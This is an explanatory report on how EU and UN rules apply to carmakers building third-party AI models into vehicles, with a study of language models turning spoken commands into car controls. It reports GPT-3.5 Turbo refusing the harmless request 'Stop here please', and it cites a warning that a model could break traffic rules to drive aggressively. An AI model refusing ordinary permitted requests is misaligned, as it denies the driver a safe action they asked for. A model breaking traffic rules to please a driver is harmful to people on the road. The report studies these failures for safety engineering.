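Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the providers need to comply with the Act. High-risk systems include safety components used in managing road traffic or electricity supply. The article does not list particular documents, and it protects trade secrets. It also exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act's recitals only encourage these suppliers to use model cards and similar documents.

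These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that want to build these models into their own systems enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, its acceptable uses, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers must also keep the documentation up to date and publish a summary of the training content.

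This list has large gaps for a safety engineer. Annex XII does not require a record of known failures, error rates for particular conditions or advance notice of changes. Providers of free and open models must still publish the summary, but they do not have to supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. An ordinary pedestrian detector is not a general-purpose model, so Article 53 does not apply to it.

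Cars are mostly outside the high-risk rules. Under Article 2, most of the Act does not apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older laws, including the one on vehicle type approval. Article 107 instead requires the European Commission to take account of the Act's technical requirements when it writes future rules for safety-related AI in vehicles. The Article 25 duty to make a written agreement is not one of those requirements, so the future rules need not include it. Article 53 is more useful to a carmaker because it places duties on the model's provider whatever product the model ends up in. A carmaker that builds a commercial language model into its cars should therefore be able to ask for the Annex XII documentation.

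### The Cyber Resilience Act and the rules for vehicles

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024), which covers the security of products that contain software, is stricter about components. Under Article 13, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including free and open-source ones, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, share any fix it writes, and address the vulnerability in its own product. It must also draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the components it uses directly, but it need not publish the list.

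The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. They would give integrators earlier warning of security faults. But a model that fails to detect people under umbrellas has no security vulnerability in the usual sense, so this law would not require anyone to report the problem.

The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices and vehicles covered by the EU's general vehicle safety regulation. Carmakers must instead follow two United Nations regulations that the EU has made compulsory for new vehicles. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to show how it manages security risks from its suppliers. Regulation 156 requires it to identify the software versions in its type-approved systems and to assess before each update whether the change could affect those systems or the vehicle's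 safety.

Both regulations place the duty on the carmaker and leave it to get the information it needs from its suppliers. The contract for a purchased model should therefore require notice of every change, a report of any newly found weakness, results for each condition the carmaker has specified, and continued access to the accepted version. A supplier that will not show its training data to a customer might let an independent assessor examine them. A model from a public hub usually comes with nobody to sign such a contract, so the carmaker must keep its own copy, maintain its own list of failures, and treat every new release as a component it has not yet accepted.

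## A test case: general-purpose language models in vehicle control

A carmaker that wants drivers to give instructions in ordinary speech will probably use a general-purpose language model, usually a hosted one, that another company has trained on huge amounts of text to handle almost any request. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (June 2026) tested what happens when language models turn a driver's words into commands for a car, then tried to write a safety argument for the result. Three of them work at the University of York and the fourth at Jaguar Land Rover. The study is small, but it examines both how the component behaves and what evidence a carmaker would need to accept it.

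### From a spoken request to a vehicle command

Feakins and colleagues used Talk2Drive, an open-source system from Purdue University, which works in four steps:

1. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, converts the driver's words into text.
2. The software adds the text to a prompt for the current situation, such as driving on a highway.
3. A language model responds to the prompt with a command, for instance to change the target speed.
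4. The car's computer runs the command.

Talk2Drive's developers had already tried it in a Lexus, with GPT-4 as the language model. According to their paper *LLM4AD* (2024), the prompt also gave the car's speed, the speed limit, the weather and the nearby traffic. If a driver asked the car to drive more conservatively, GPT-4 might return a lower target speed for Autoware, the open-source driving software that steered the car. Before running a command, the system checked that its format was valid and its values sensible. For example, it would reject an instruction to move left from the leftmost lane. A person always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

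The seven drivers in the trial took over at least 56 per cent less often with GPT-4 than with a system that responded to keywords. They took over when they disliked how the car was driving, so this result measures satisfaction more than safety. GPT-4 needed about 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to reply, which the developers considered acceptable for requests about driving style but "entirely unsuitable" for emergency braking. They therefore used GPT-4 to adjust settings and left urgent reactions to the car's own controllers. In a separate simulator benchmark, their best GPT-4 configuration had a collision rate of 0.9 per cent, and they concluded that language models should not directly control safety-critical functions.

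### Four models and 30 commands

Feakins and colleagues kept Talk2Drive's sequence of steps, fixed small compatibility problems and added timing measurements. They compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (the system's default) and GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, someone spoke the same 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for highway, intersection and parking situations. The researchers turned off the feature that remembers a driver's earlier requests.

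They compared each model's command with the one Talk2Drive's keyword rules would choose. This measures only agreement with the rules, which can be wrong. The table gives the results and the distance a car would travel at 50 km/h during the longest delay.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled in the longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 64 m | 17 of 30 |
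| GPT 5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 63 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 73 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105.07 s | about 1.5 km | 19 of 30 |

### Late answers

The longest delay matters more than the average, because a driver may need a prompt response to any command. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest on average, but its slowest response took slightly longer than GPT 5.2's. Thirty commands are also too few to show much about how long the worst delays could be. Even if they were a random sample of what drivers say, up to one command in ten could take Claude Opus 4.5 longer than 5.24 seconds, at 95 per cent confidence.

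A very late command may be worse than none. Suppose a driver asks to move left and the model's command arrives 105 seconds later, when a lorry is in that lane. Unless the software discards old commands or checks the lane again, the car may begin a manoeuvre the driver no longer wants.

Feakins and colleagues attribute Gemini's delays to reasoning, the intermediate steps that some models generate before they answer. They gave up on testing a second reasoning model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow. These delays are too long for steering or stopping, but a passenger choosing a car park could tolerate a wait, so their conclusion that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars goes too far.

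### Wrong commands and a refusal to stop

In the most troubling result, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused one of the simplest requests. When the driver said "Stop here please" at the intersection, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models and the keyword rules all chose the command to stop.

Developers train general-purpose models to decline harmful requests, and this training can make a model decline harmless ones too. A chat user can rephrase the question, but in a car the refusal means the system fails to take a safe action the driver asked for. Talk2Drive's format check would not prevent this, because it would reject the model's reply as an invalid command and leave the car driving as before.

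Other errors began with the transcription. In the Claude run, Whisper produced no text when the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system still chose to change to the left lane. That command would pass both of Talk2Drive's checks if there were a lane on the left. In the GPT 5.2 run, Whisper transcribed a request to leave easily after an event as Welsh, but GPT 5.2 still chose the right command. Whisper also reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you", and Gemini chose to stop, as the driver had wanted. These two correct commands offer little reassurance, because the driver's words were missing from the transcripts.

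A model can also agree with the keyword rules and still be wrong. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rules and all four models chose a change to the left lane. The driver had not asked for that, though it may be a sensible way to overtake. When the driver said "The front vehicle is weird", the rules and three models chose to move right. GPT 5.2 adjusted the speed instead, which counted as a disagreement but may have been safer.

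The scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models. A difference of four commands in 30 could easily be due to chance. The models also did not all receive the same text, because someone spoke the commands again for each run. Whisper's average word error rate was about 9 per cent in the Gemini run and 17 per cent in the GPT 5.2 run.

Feakins and colleagues present the tests as evidence that these failures can occur even in favourable conditions, but do not claim to know how often they happen. Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*. Newer models may be faster or refuse less often, but a carmaker would have to show this for the model it chose. Once engineers know that a component can refuse to stop a car, the safety case needs a defence against that refusal, however rare.

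### What the safety argument leaves unsupported

Feakins and colleagues begin their safety argument by claiming that the voice-controlled feature is safe in a particular vehicle and area of use. They then focus on one hazard, delayed steering, and two possible causes, latency and poor value alignment. In ISO/PAS 8800, value alignment refers to whether an AI system's behaviour matches human values and what people intend the system to do.

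The measured delays do not support the claim about latency. To support it, the carmaker needs a suitable model, enough computing power, and continued testing and monitoring. The carmaker can choose a faster model or improve the car's network connection, but it cannot ensure that a hosted service responds within a fixed time when the supplier's computers are busy or the car is in a tunnel.

The claim about alignment requires evidence at three stages:

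- **Choosing the model.** The carmaker needs to know how the supplier trained and tested it, as well as how it handles driving commands. It can test the commands itself, but only the supplier has the training records.
- **Evaluating and correcting it.** Feakins and colleagues found errors with every model and think a carmaker would need to train its chosen model further on driving commands. The supplier decides whether that is possible. OpenAI has already closed its self-service training to new customers, and existing customers will be unable to start new training after 6 January 2027.
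- **Adding guardrails.** A common method is to write rules into the prompt, but the model that misunderstands the driver may also misunderstand the rules. Feakins and colleagues could not say how a separate safety monitor would work, so they left this part of the argument incomplete too.

Further training could also change which requests the model refuses, as it did with Llama 2. The carmaker therefore needs the supplier to explain refusals, offer a suitable way to correct them and report changes. A supplier with millions of other customers has little reason to do this for one carmaker.

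A carmaker may not have to solve value alignment before it can deal with a language model's refusal to stop the car. A conventional program can recognise the word "stop" and send the command without consulting the model. It may misrecognise the driver's words, but it cannot refuse the request. Alignment is much harder to avoid when the request is open to interpretation, as with "I'm really in a hurry". *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns of the opposite failure, in which a poorly aligned model breaks traffic rules to satisfy a request to drive aggressively.

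### Taking the pipeline through the acceptance steps

The following example is an illustration, because Feakins and colleagues did not assess Talk2Drive as existing software. Suppose a carmaker wants to use the pipeline with a hosted model to let a driver stop the car, change lanes or adjust its speed by voice.

The first step is to write requirements. The carmaker might require the car to start slowing within one second of the driver saying "stop", and never to change lanes unless the driver has clearly asked. Unclear speech should produce no command. These requirements are easy to write because they cover a short list of actions. A requirement to "drive in a way that suits the passenger" would be much harder to test.

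Next, the carmaker has to identify the version of each part. It can keep its own copy of Talk2Drive, the prompts and the downloadable Whisper model. It has only a version label for the hosted language model and would need a contract that fixes the version.

The illustration stops at the third step, gathering evidence. Whisper alone took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average, so the pipeline would miss the one-second limit even if the language model answered instantly. A faster speech recogniser would not remove the language model's own delays, which sometimes lasted several seconds. Like the downloaded detector that decides alone when to brake, the language model would probably also get the rating that ISO/PAS 8926 does not recommend.

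Refusals would be easier to test than delays. Supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand would take 4,600 commands, which GPT 5.2 could process in about four hours at its average speed in the study. The commands would have to include different accents, phrasings and background noise in realistic proportions.

The carmaker could return to the first step and give the model a smaller role. Drivers would use the brake pedal or a button to stop, and the language model would handle only requests about comfort, such as a gentler driving style. Containment could then provide much of the protection. Conventional software would keep the speed and the distance to other vehicles within safe limits, discard any command more than two seconds old and ignore empty transcriptions. The car could also ask the driver to confirm a lane change, because a monitor can check whether a lane is clear but not whether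 it is the lane the driver meant.

Updates, the last step, would be difficult even for this reduced version. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, and may give less for safety or legal reasons. It advises customers to compare the old and new models on representative requests. A carmaker would also have to repeat its safety tests.

The four models in the study show how quickly this can become necessary. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, listed GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that OpenAI would withdraw later that year, and warned that requests for a withdrawn version would fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told customers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had no closing date when Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about one on Google's developer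 forum (*Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*), and was promised only two weeks' notice for preview models. GPT 5.2 was not on OpenAI's list of planned withdrawals in November.

Running a model in the car would remove the dependence on a hosted service. Talk2Drive's developers also built such a system, training a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 pairs of images and instructions. It responded in 1.6 to 2.0 seconds, compared with about 5 to 6 seconds for the hosted GPT-4o in the same tests. The model would still be too slow for the emergency stop, and it would still be based on another company's pre-trained model.

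### SimLingo, where the developers control more of the training

A developer with access to the training can get closer to the evidence that Feakins and colleagues lacked. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts a car's path and speed directly from a camera image and an instruction. They trained it on 3.1 million samples from a rule-based driver in a driving simulator. For the same scene, they also calculated what would happen under different instructions, including dangerous ones such as driving into an object, and labelled each instruction as safe or unsafe. The model has one mode in which it must predict how the car would follow any instruction, without the car carrying it out, and another in which it must reject unsafe instructions.

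*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses SimLingo to develop two templates for safety arguments. The first supports the claim that a system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second supports the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop would count against the second.

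To fill in the templates, Yu and colleagues extended the usual automotive hazard analysis to cover safe instructions as well as dangerous ones. They considered nine situations, including overtaking, stopping and reversing. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, stopping may be right at a junction but could be fatal on a level crossing.

If SimLingo refused a safe request to stop, its developers could count the similar examples in their driving data, correct any wrong labels, add more examples and retrain the model. A carmaker using Talk2Drive with a hosted model could change the prompt or find another supplier, but it could not examine how the model was trained. SimLingo's developers do not have a complete record of their model's training either, because they started from the pre-trained model InternVL2-1B, which contains a language model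 from another developer.

Yu and colleagues carried out no new tests, and their safety case covers SimLingo only in the simulator. They leave the handling of ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to later work. When Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo, it completed about 67 per cent of short simulated routes without an infraction. Better access makes it easier to investigate what went wrong on the other third, but a safety case for a real car would need far better results.
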